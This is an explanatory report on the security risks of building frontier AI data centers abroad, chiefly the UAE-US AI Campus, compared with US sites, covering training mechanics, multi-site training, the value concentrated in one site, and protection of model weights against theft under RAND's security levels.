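# Security risks of concentrating frontier AI development in overseas data centers, compared with domestic sites

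## What a frontier development site is and where such sites stand

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence models in existence at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American, make such models in very large data centers, each with hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and the electricity demand of a city. The largest known sites are all in the United States. Other governments, especially in the Gulf, now offer land, energy and capital to companies willing to build abroad, and in May 2025 President Donald Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia to build frontier data centers there. This report compares the security risks that a developer and its home country would face by making frontier models on another state's territory with the risks of staying at home.

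Companies have run data centers overseas for decades, and intelligence services have targeted them for as long. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the first paper in a nine-month Brookings project, distinguishes frontier development sites by how much value sits in a single facility and how fast a loss of access or integrity there could become a strategic disadvantage. Loss of access means the developer can no longer use the site, its chips or the data on them. Loss of integrity means the developer can no longer trust that its models, data or hardware are unaltered, even if everything still runs. The disadvantage would be a shorter lead, which is the number of months by which one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival in model capability.

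Brookings presents this as a claim to investigate. The paper doesn't estimate how likely or how severe each kind of loss would be; later papers in the series are meant to do that. Google.org, the charitable arm of a company that builds frontier models, funds the project. The paper does narrow the policy question from whether frontier data centers should ever be located abroad to which work and which assets can go to which countries, and on what conditions. Answering that question requires some knowledge of what happens inside these data centers.

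### The work inside

Frontier development covers experiments, training runs and research inference. Researchers usually start with experiments, training many small models, each with some change to the data or the method, to find out which changes are worth using in an expensive training run. In that run, the model makes predictions on batches of data, and after each batch the software adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to reduce the error. The software repeats this step an enormous number of times. Thousands of chips share each step and must pool their results before the next one begins, so they sit close together. Splitting clusters can reduce performance, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). At intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state partway through training, so that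 a fault destroys hours of work rather than months.

Research inference means running models inside the laboratory. A developer may have a model attempt many programming or mathematics problems, score the attempts and train the model further on the results. The developer may also run models to write training data, test ideas or carry out research. Serving uses the same kind of machine to answer customers' requests with the finished model.

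Serving is the only part of this work that gains much from being close to users. Customers wait for each reply and distance adds delay, which is why Brookings treats serving as sensitive to location and training as far less so. A researcher in San Francisco can start a training run in Texas or Abu Dhabi with little practical difference, provided the site has power, chips and a good data connection. The same is true of experiments and research inference. Being near foreign customers can therefore be a reason to put a serving site abroad, but a company that develops abroad must have some other reason, such as quicker access to power or the host's money.

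One campus can run both training and inference. Two buildings at OpenAI's flagship campus in Abilene, Texas, were doing so in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Operators can reassign suitable chips from one to the other with little visible change to outsiders. Industry statistics are also little help in working out how much computing goes to development. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that inference will overtake training in energy demand from 2027, but also an August 2025 report by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, which found the trend unclear. "Inference" in such figures can include laboratory use as well as customer traffic, so a growing share for inference need not mean a shrinking share for development.

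### What a site holds

*The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), attributes the large majority of a data center's capital cost to computing equipment. A developer that loses its chips cannot train, experiment or serve at that scale during the replacement time, the months needed to bring equivalent capacity into use elsewhere. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3, a single processor about the size of a dinner plate, is much harder to steal.

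Model weights are files, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the research or the training. The developer still has its own copy and may not notice the theft. A rival that steals a checkpoint gets an unfinished model it can continue training. If the developer loses its only recent checkpoint to a fire or a seizure, it has to repeat all the work since the last surviving one. A rival that stole training data would not have to collect, license or generate it. Research secrets, meaning the code, training methods and experimental results that a developer keeps private, can stay useful for longer than any one model because they help a rival build the next.

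An intruder can also alter weights, data or code without stealing or destroying them. The developer then has a model of doubtful value and may have to retrain from a version it still trusts.

Backups limit the damage from losing a site, but they don't prevent theft, and each extra copy must also be guarded. After Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, most customers resumed work from copies elsewhere, but Amazon could not restore data stored solely in one zone of its UAE system, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. A developer that loses a site but has a second copy of its checkpoint elsewhere loses chips and time, but not the checkpoint.

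A site that only serves customers needs the released model's weights to answer requests, but it can do without checkpoints, unreleased models, training data and most research secrets. Moving serving abroad while keeping development at home therefore exposes less than moving both, but it still puts the released weights overseas.

### Where the compute stands

Compute here means computing capacity, mostly specialized AI chips and the power to run them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the United States had about 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers in 2025, and China about 15%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share at less than 5%.

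The newest estimate, an October 2026 tally in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. It tracks chips, largely through customs records, while the older 75% figure covers known clusters, so the difference between the two is not evidence of an American decline.

China's share is the least certain of these numbers. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat counts of Chinese clusters as lower bounds because so little about them is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share at about an eighth of the world's compute, including foreign machines that Chinese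 companies rent over the internet. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that American export rules generally permitted such rental. Chinese companies thus already depend on data centers under another government's jurisdiction.

National shares are based on where chips are, which is an imperfect guide to who uses them or for what. According to Epoch AI, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. For example, SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 in Memphis, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. In May 2026, Epoch AI also found that the leading labs did not use most of the world's AI compute. The American share of frontier development could therefore differ considerably from 72%, and the list of the largest sites suggests that it is higher. The table lists the five largest sites in use in late November 2026, based on Epoch AI's estimates from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. An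 H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (for Anthropic) | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (for OpenAI) | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
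| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its survey covered 44% of global AI compute in September 2026. The survey is still unlikely to have missed a gigawatt-scale site, because the buildings, cooling plant and power lines would be hard to hide from satellites.

No known site outside the United States has nearly as much computing power as the largest American sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of China's largest sites, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia, has 170 MW of power capacity and the computing power of 81,000 H100s. In early November, Epoch AI put the site's computing power at 7% of Colossus 2's, but its current figures for the two sites give closer to 5.5%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appeared to have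 less computing power than New Carlisle alone.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of a gigawatt or more in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil that total almost 24 GW, compared with 15.7 GW for the 99 sites in Epoch AI's survey. But announcing a project is far easier than building one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its British project in April 2026, citing regulation and the cost of energy.

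### The UAE-US AI Campus

The largest item on that list is also the best documented. Press reports often confuse the UAE-US AI Campus with Stargate UAE, its first phase. The campus is the master plan, which covers about 26 square kilometers near Abu Dhabi and has room for up to 5 GW of data centers. Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster within it. The lead partner is G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. OpenAI's May 2025 announcement, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, lists the other partners as Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The UAE also agreed to invest in OpenAI's American sites, and to cut its AI ties with China in return for advanced American chips, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

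Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt at $30 billion. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) gives a similar figure for all 5 GW, up from about $20 billion in the spring of 2025. The figure for 5 GW cannot be right if it includes the chips, because Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates $37.9 billion for the first gigawatt alone.

Most public descriptions of the campus's purpose are about serving models to users. The partners promised "low latency inferencing", meaning quick replies to users, in a joint press release summarized in Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*. The UAE was betting that American companies would want servers near users in Africa and India, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Larry Ellison,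 Oracle's chairman, spoke of connecting every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said that the campus could serve roughly half the world's population, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). OpenAI described the wider Stargate program more loosely, as a way to build "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world" in pursuit of artificial general intelligence, which could include development too.

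Work on the site has progressed, but it is hard to tell how far. In May 2026 the ambassador reported that the first advanced chips had reached the country. In August an executive of Khazna, the data center company building the campus, told Khaleej Times that two 100 MW buildings were enclosed and being fitted with equipment, and that customers would receive capacity before the end of the year (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). The executive has a commercial interest in reporting progress. Epoch AI, which has no such interest, still listed the site at zero megawatts on November 18, with 200 MW expected in December 2026 and the full gigawatt around January 2028. Its latest satellite image was a year old by then, so those dates are projections from early construction. Capacity beyond the first gigawatt is only planned, and following Iranian attacks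 on the region, the UAE will probably spread it across several locations.

The campus's commercial position is weaker than the publicity of 2025 implied. OpenAI was expected to take 20% of the campus, or 1 GW, which is the whole of the first phase. By September 2026 it had signed no lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tom's Hardware. OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi in the autumn, but they cover energy, investment and public-sector applications rather than a lease on data center space (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

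On current estimates and trends, Stargate UAE would be a major frontier development site if OpenAI wanted to use it that way, though not the largest. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 MW would hold about 253,000 H100-equivalents. That is a sixth of Colossus 2 today, but it falls between the single-site world records of February and June 2025 and would be ample for experiments and research inference. The full gigawatt would hold about 2 million, more than any site now in use. But the single-site record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and if it keeps that pace, it will be near 5 million in January 2028, when the cluster is complete.

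### Whether anyone develops frontier models abroad

No clear public evidence shows an American lab training a frontier model outside the United States. The Abilene campus, where both training and inference are documented, is domestic. The Stargate UAE partners have advertised that site for inference, and none of its capacity was confirmed to be in use in November 2026.

*The Landlord Question*, Marks's analysis of Saudi Arabia's data center plans, finds the same pattern across the Gulf. The announced training partnerships are limited, and the volume of inference contracts is much larger. Marks attributes this partly to legal uncertainty and partly to timing. American labs have committed most of their training compute through 2027 in long-term deals with Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the chip designer Broadcom, which leaves only marginal training runs to place elsewhere. Those companies own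 data centers in many countries, so a contract with one of them does not by itself determine where the work is done.

The absence of public evidence supports a fairly confident statement about the biggest training runs, but very little about the rest of frontier development. A frontier training run needs one of the world's largest clusters, which satellites can find. Experiments and research inference need far less computing power, and a company could do either at an overseas serving site without telling anyone. The public record also offers little assurance about the future, because the commitments that Marks describes expire at about the time Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi.

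## Why so much value collects in one site

Developers prefer to train models on very large campuses because the chips in a training run have to exchange enormous amounts of data at every step. They could in principle rent chips wherever there was spare power instead, and train one model on all of them.

### How a training step works

In data parallelism, software starts each training step by dividing a batch of data among groups of chips. Each group has a copy of the model and calculates how every weight should change to reduce the error on its share of the data. The groups then exchange and average their proposed changes and apply the result to every copy, so that the copies match before the next step. A group that finishes early has to wait for the others. Mark Russinovich, a Microsoft executive, says in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that a delay in any part of the process leaves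 the rest of the chips idle.

A frontier model is too large for a single chip, so each group also divides its copy among many chips, which pass intermediate results to one another during the step. The length of the cables between these chips affects performance. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the company built its Atlanta data center with two stories so that it could stack racks above one another and use shorter cables. The chips there communicate at 800 gigabits per second.

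If a developer split the training of a model with one trillion weights between two sites, each site would have to send the other 2 terabytes (16 terabits) of updates at every step, assuming two bytes per weight. This would take 1.6 seconds over a link of 10 terabits per second. It would take 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second, which is an eighth of the speed of one chip's connection in Atlanta.

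How much this matters depends on how long each step takes. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a hypothetical run, far larger than any so far, with steps of about 5 seconds. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, needed about 235,000 steps, which would allow 37 seconds per step in a 100-day run.

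| Speed of the link | Time to send 2 terabytes | Compared with a 5-second step | Compared with a 37-second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 32 steps | 4.3 steps |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 32% of a step | 4.3% of a step |
| 64 terabits per second | 0.25 seconds | 5% of a step | 0.7% of a step |

The table's figures are for chips that stop computing while the data moves. Software can remove part of the delay by sending some updates while the chips are still calculating others, but most of the delay remains when a transfer lasts many times longer than the step.

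Distance adds little delay. A signal in optical fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so 13,000 km of cable, roughly the distance from Abu Dhabi to Texas, would add 65 milliseconds each way. Bandwidth is the harder problem. The 64 terabits per second in the last row is about a third of the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable that Epoch AI uses for comparison. To include a Gulf site in an American training run, a developer would have to either secure a large part of an undersea cable's capacity, compress the updates, or exchange them less often.

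### Training across several sites

Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one data center, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, though it is unclear how many there were or how far apart. Google split the later Gemini 2.5 run among nearby buildings. Epoch AI suspects there were two to four, possibly on one campus. Nvidia has tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion weights, using two data centers 1,000 km apart.

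Microsoft has gone further in building for multi-site training. In November 2025 it announced a dedicated fiber network between its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire, so that both could work on the same job. Microsoft said it had to spread the work across distant sites because of where land and power were available. It didn't finish the Wisconsin site until June 2026, according to the Russian technology outlet ServerNews (*Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине*, 2026), and the announcement gave no efficiency figures for a training run across the two sites. The announcement is good evidence that Microsoft expects to need multi-site training, but weaker evidence of how well it works.

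Epoch AI's hypothetical run tests how far the approach could go with good connections. It uses 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity, for a total of 10 GW. A 4,800 km fiber ring connects them at 6 petabits per second, 30 times MAREA's capacity. The model has 72 trillion weights, and the sites can exchange updates in about 220 milliseconds. Even if no communication overlaps with computation, the run takes at most 5% longer than on one campus. The network costs about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

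The calculation assumes that engineers have already solved coordination between chips inside each site, and that the developer can get permits to lay fiber across many states. Companies still prefer a single campus when they can get the power, because each link between sites can fail, and splitting a run makes it harder to save checkpoints and schedule work. A single campus can also run future training methods that need more communication than a distributed network might be able to handle. Epoch AI expects developers to split their largest runs mainly above 10 GW, and each site would still be enormous, using hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts.

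Another approach lets each site take many training steps on its own before exchanging anything. Google's researchers call their version DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a form in which the sites no longer wait for one another. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more data, and sends the merged result back.

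*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Models trained in the two ways had almost the same average benchmark accuracy, at 64.1% and 64.4%. However, the paper compares quality only up to 9 billion weights, less than a hundredth of the trillion in the example above.

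Other results suggest that the loss of quality grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI calculates from earlier DiLoCo experiments that going from one group of chips to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 groups implies that a developer would need six times as much compute as on one site. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a more detailed simulation of small groups of chips connected by ordinary internet links. In this simulation, the share of computing work that is as useful as it would be in a single cluster falls from about 0.80 with two groups to 0.15 with 625.

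Rahman fitted the main parts of the simulation to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated far beyond them. The largest real DiLoCo run that Rahman lists trained a model with 72.7 billion weights. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, and they describe a much harder case than a few gigawatt campuses linked by dedicated fiber. Together, the studies suggest that a developer could divide a frontier run among several large sites in one country with a modest loss of efficiency, while a run spread over hundreds of small sites with slow connections would waste most of its computing power.

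Splitting a run across sites also gives a thief more places to steal the model, because in data parallelism every site has a complete copy. But losing one site does less damage. In simulations by Douillard and colleagues, the remaining groups keep training when one fails. With 2.4 million chips, conventional training did useful work 40% of the time, compared with 86% for training in 16 independent groups. The simulations used a pessimistic failure rate of once a year per chip. Rahman cites Meta figures of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one per chip every six years.

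### The value of a gigawatt site

The two recent cost estimates for the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE are $30 billion and $37.9 billion. An older calculation by Epoch AI, using prices for Nvidia's GB200 racks, comes to about $24 billion per gigawatt, with $15 billion for the racks and $9 billion for construction.

Computing equipment accounts for about 70% of a data center's capital cost according to Epoch AI, and about 80% according to Bank of America (both cited in Phillips-Robins et al.). At those shares, the two recent totals imply $21 billion to $30 billion of chips, servers and related equipment on one campus. The share is likely to rise, since Bank of America projects 84% for data centers with Nvidia's Rubin chips.

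Most of this value doesn't last long. Operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, so equipment lost in a site's third year is worth far less than it cost. By then, being able to use the equipment may matter more than its resale value. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW site with current Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. If revenue grew in proportion to size, a gigawatt site would earn nearly $2 billion a month. A developer that uses the site for research gives up most of that income, presumably because it expects the research to be worth more.

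Brookings points out that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by damaging its cooling systems, transformers or generators, without destroying the chips. These parts account for a small share of the capital cost, but everything else depends on them.

One site can also hold a large share of a developer's computing capacity, even if it holds only a small share of the world's. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centers held less than 2% of all AI compute. Epoch AI also converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity at the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would exceed that total, at about 2 million. OpenAI's capacity has grown since then, so losing a gigawatt would now remove a smaller but still substantial share of it.

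Model weights and research secrets have no market price. The cost of repeating a training run is a rough estimate of what the weights are worth, but it leaves out the months a thief would save. The best available guide to the value of research secrets is what developers spend on discovering them.

### Experiments and research inference

The final training run of a released model uses only a small part of a developer's research compute. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, according to Epoch AI. About a tenth of that, $500 million, went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

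These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors before the year ended, and Epoch AI had to assume how the company spread research costs over time. But the pattern also holds at two Chinese developers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses stock market filings to estimate that final runs accounted for 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These estimates have wide margins of error, and they measure spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of computation is probably smaller than their share of spending.

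Newer figures are less detailed. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. A Voronoi chart labels the same sum as research and development compute and puts inference at $2.7 billion. Total spending has since risen sharply. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Neither figure separates development from serving, so the 2024 proportions may no longer apply.

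Experimental results are valuable because a rival can learn from them what to try and what to avoid. Denain and Wu argue that a competitor who learned which methods work could reproduce a leading developer's results for a fraction of the original cost. Some evidence suggests the saving would not be very large. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spent much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they could already learn from published papers and the behavior of leading models. Stolen code and complete experimental records would presumably help more than public information, but none of these studies measures how much more.

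Experiments and research inference don't have to take place on one campus. Experiments are often small, separate jobs, and Epoch AI considers generating synthetic data and practice attempts at problems easier to distribute than the main training run. Prime Intellect, an American startup, distributed this kind of work on a small scale, using more than 800 separate groups of equipment to help train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Most of these groups generated attempts at problems using slightly outdated copies of the model, while other machines used the scored attempts to update it. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model, according to Epoch AI.

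These activities still tend to collect around the largest clusters for economic reasons. Microsoft describes keeping a shared pool of chips busy by moving many kinds of work around it, including training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A developer that has paid for a campus large enough for a frontier run has a strong incentive to use it for research before and after that run. The campus then accumulates code, results and unreleased models as well as chips. Spreading the research across more sites would reduce what one fire could destroy, but each site that generated training data from an unreleased model would need a copy of that model's weights.

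A developer that kept its final training runs at home but moved the rest of its research abroad could place most of its development spending, and much of what it had learned, under a foreign government's jurisdiction. A rule that covered only large training runs would not cover the research moved abroad.

### One building, one region or one host state

Having several sites protects a developer only against events that can't affect all of them. If a fire or cooling failure is confined to one building, a second building on the same campus is enough. A regional war, storm or grid failure can affect several campuses at once, so protecting against these events requires sites much farther apart. The Iranian attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centers, for example, defeated the redundancy the company had built across its zones there.

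Spreading data centers across a host country does not protect them from its government, which can order all of them to stop work, hand over data or refuse entry to foreign staff. A developer can therefore lose all its sites there at once, even if none is damaged.

The UAE probably plans to spread later phases of the Abu Dhabi campus across several locations, which would make it harder for one strike to disable the full 5 GW. All the locations would still be in a small country close to Iran and subject to the Emirati government. Placing half the capacity in Saudi Arabia would divide it between two governments but leave it in the same region. Placing half in Canada would divide it between two regions as well, but would require securing sites in two very different places and dealing with two legal systems.

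A home country can also be more dependent on one host than any of its companies appears to be. If five American developers of equal size each put a fifth of their development compute in the same country, each would still have four-fifths elsewhere. But a single decision by the host could remove a fifth of the group's capacity at once, and the companies would then compete for the same replacement chips and power. This is the main argument for capping the share of compute in any one country, since each company has little reason to consider its rivals' exposure.

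Brookings compares a possible concentration of AI data centers overseas with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, but notes that the data centers are unlikely to become as concentrated. If training clusters that are slow and expensive to replace did gather in a few foreign countries, the United States might still have to take on new commitments to defend them.

Much of the concentration described here is just as great at sites in the United States. Colossus 2 in Tennessee will have more computing power than the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi site for most of the time that gigawatt is under construction, and a fire at Colossus 2 would destroy the same kind of equipment. Stolen model weights are equally useful to a thief whether they were copied in Texas or in the Gulf. A single grid failure could also cut power to several American campuses in the same region.

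American developers can spread their work across regions without involving another government, as Microsoft has done with Wisconsin and Atlanta. Their work remains highly concentrated in their own country. The US government could still restrict or close their sites, but no foreign government could do so to gain leverage over the United States. A French or British company that trained its models in Texas would be in a different position, because the United States would be a foreign host.

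## Theft of model weights and research secrets

A data center's location makes little difference to hackers who attack over a network, since they can do so from almost anywhere. It matters much more for theft that requires a person or device near the machines, because location affects who works at the site, who the neighbors are and which government's security services protect it.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, is the most widely used analysis of this kind of theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and lists 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories. Five categories mostly cover remote attacks: running unauthorized code, using stolen credentials, breaking the access control system, bypassing the main defenses, and attacks specific to AI. The other four are unusual access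 to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and placing a spy among job applicants. Many attacks in these four categories need someone near the machines, or someone who handles the equipment before it arrives.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual access to networks, so the evidence is weakest for the risks that a foreign location changes most.

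A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without entering the data center or its internal network. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying its models this way, according to a 2025 Financial Times report summarized in Babel's *FT*. Moving a data center would not make distillation easier or harder.

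### The five security levels

RAND defines five levels of security by the attacker that each should stop. Each level adds to the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers with no particular target | Access controls, multifactor logins, encryption where practical |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, visitor logs |
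| 3 | Criminal hacking groups, terrorist organizations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, searches for unauthorized devices, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during computation, four layers |
| 5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight layers |

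Levels 4 and 5 differ mainly in how much effort a state makes. RAND assumes that leading institutions can carry out more than 100 level 4 operations a year but reserve level 5 operations for a handful of targets. In its summary of the report, RAND (2024) estimates that an amateur has a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting a known type of weakness in the software that runs a model, compared with more than 80% for the most capable state. These figures are expert judgments about an ordinary technology company, not measured success rates.

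RAND's experts mostly agreed on what levels 1 and 2 should include, but were deeply divided over levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### Where developers stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said neither had fully reached level 3.

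Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is stronger evidence, since a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in the report that its defenses were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), OpenAI told the Financial Times that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* notes that the newspaper gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

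Progress has been slower than RAND thought possible. In 2024 it named seven priority measures, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, all of which it considered feasible within a year. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and approaching level 3, and the newspaper's account 18 months later was similar. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that a company could put in place within six to 12 months. A developer that started when RAND published the list in August 2026 would finish between February and August 2027, and would still be below the levels designed to stop state intelligence services.

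*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since postponed its next training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which suggests that a capable attacker might have had many openings before.

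### What the highest level would require

RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. A nonprofit task force has since drafted a standard for it, with advice from security staff at the leading developers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) describes the attack that level 5 should withstand as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

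The draft would disconnect the development network from the internet and all other networks. The most sensitive weights would sit in smaller isolated areas within it, called weight enclaves. Only software the developer had tested and approved could run there, and a physical limit on outgoing traffic would apply even if an attacker defeated the other defenses.

The building would resemble a government facility for handling secret intelligence. It would have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio emissions, and interlocking doors that admit people one at a time. Only staff with the highest of five vetting grades could enter unescorted, and two of them would have to be there at all times. Everyone else, including equipment suppliers, would need a constant escort. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough and suggest that developers may need the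 government's help.

A developer that has doubts about the staff of an overseas site also can't rely on current chips to keep its weights secret from them. Some of the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor, so they may fail if an attacker controls the server. Chipmakers generally don't design these protections to withstand physical attacks.

The standard would make it harder to split a training run between sites. Each enclave must stay within one facility, and any transfer too large for its traffic limit must travel on encrypted storage media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across distant sites may be infeasible under these rules. As a speculative alternative, they suggest that sites exchange updates once a day on physical media. A developer training in both Texas and Abu Dhabi would then have to send drives containing its most valuable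 data across a border every day. Keeping the run on one campus would avoid these shipments but concentrate more value there.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

Developers limit how fast data can leave a site because model weights are such large files. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link of 10 gigabits per second could carry the file out in about 27 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take about 18.5 days.

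| Speed of outgoing link | 2 terabytes of weights | 500 megabytes of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 4 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 40 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 6.7 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 67 minutes |

A thief might finish a 27-minute transfer before anyone had investigated an alarm. An 18-day transfer gives the security team much more time to notice and stop it, if someone is monitoring the traffic. The developer can also block most connections. According to Babel, by 2025 OpenAI's systems could not connect to the internet without specific approval. RAND's level 4 enforces the limit on outgoing data in hardware, because an attacker who controls a site's software could remove a limit set in software.

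Some of RAND's experts thought developers could adopt these limits with little effect on legitimate work, while others considered them both ineffective and very disruptive. The effect of the limits depends partly on what the site does. At about six bytes per word, 10 megabits per second is enough for 200,000 words of plain text per second, which would cover a great deal of research output. But a serving site that sent 50 words per second to each of a million users would need 2.4 gigabits per second. A thief who could use all that capacity could copy the 2-terabyte file in less than two hours.

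But legitimate development also requires large outbound transfers. Copying a checkpoint to a backup site moves as much data as stealing it would, and training across several sites can move that much at every step. A developer that wants both a strict limit on outbound data and protection against losing the site has to make exceptions for such transfers or carry the data on physical media.

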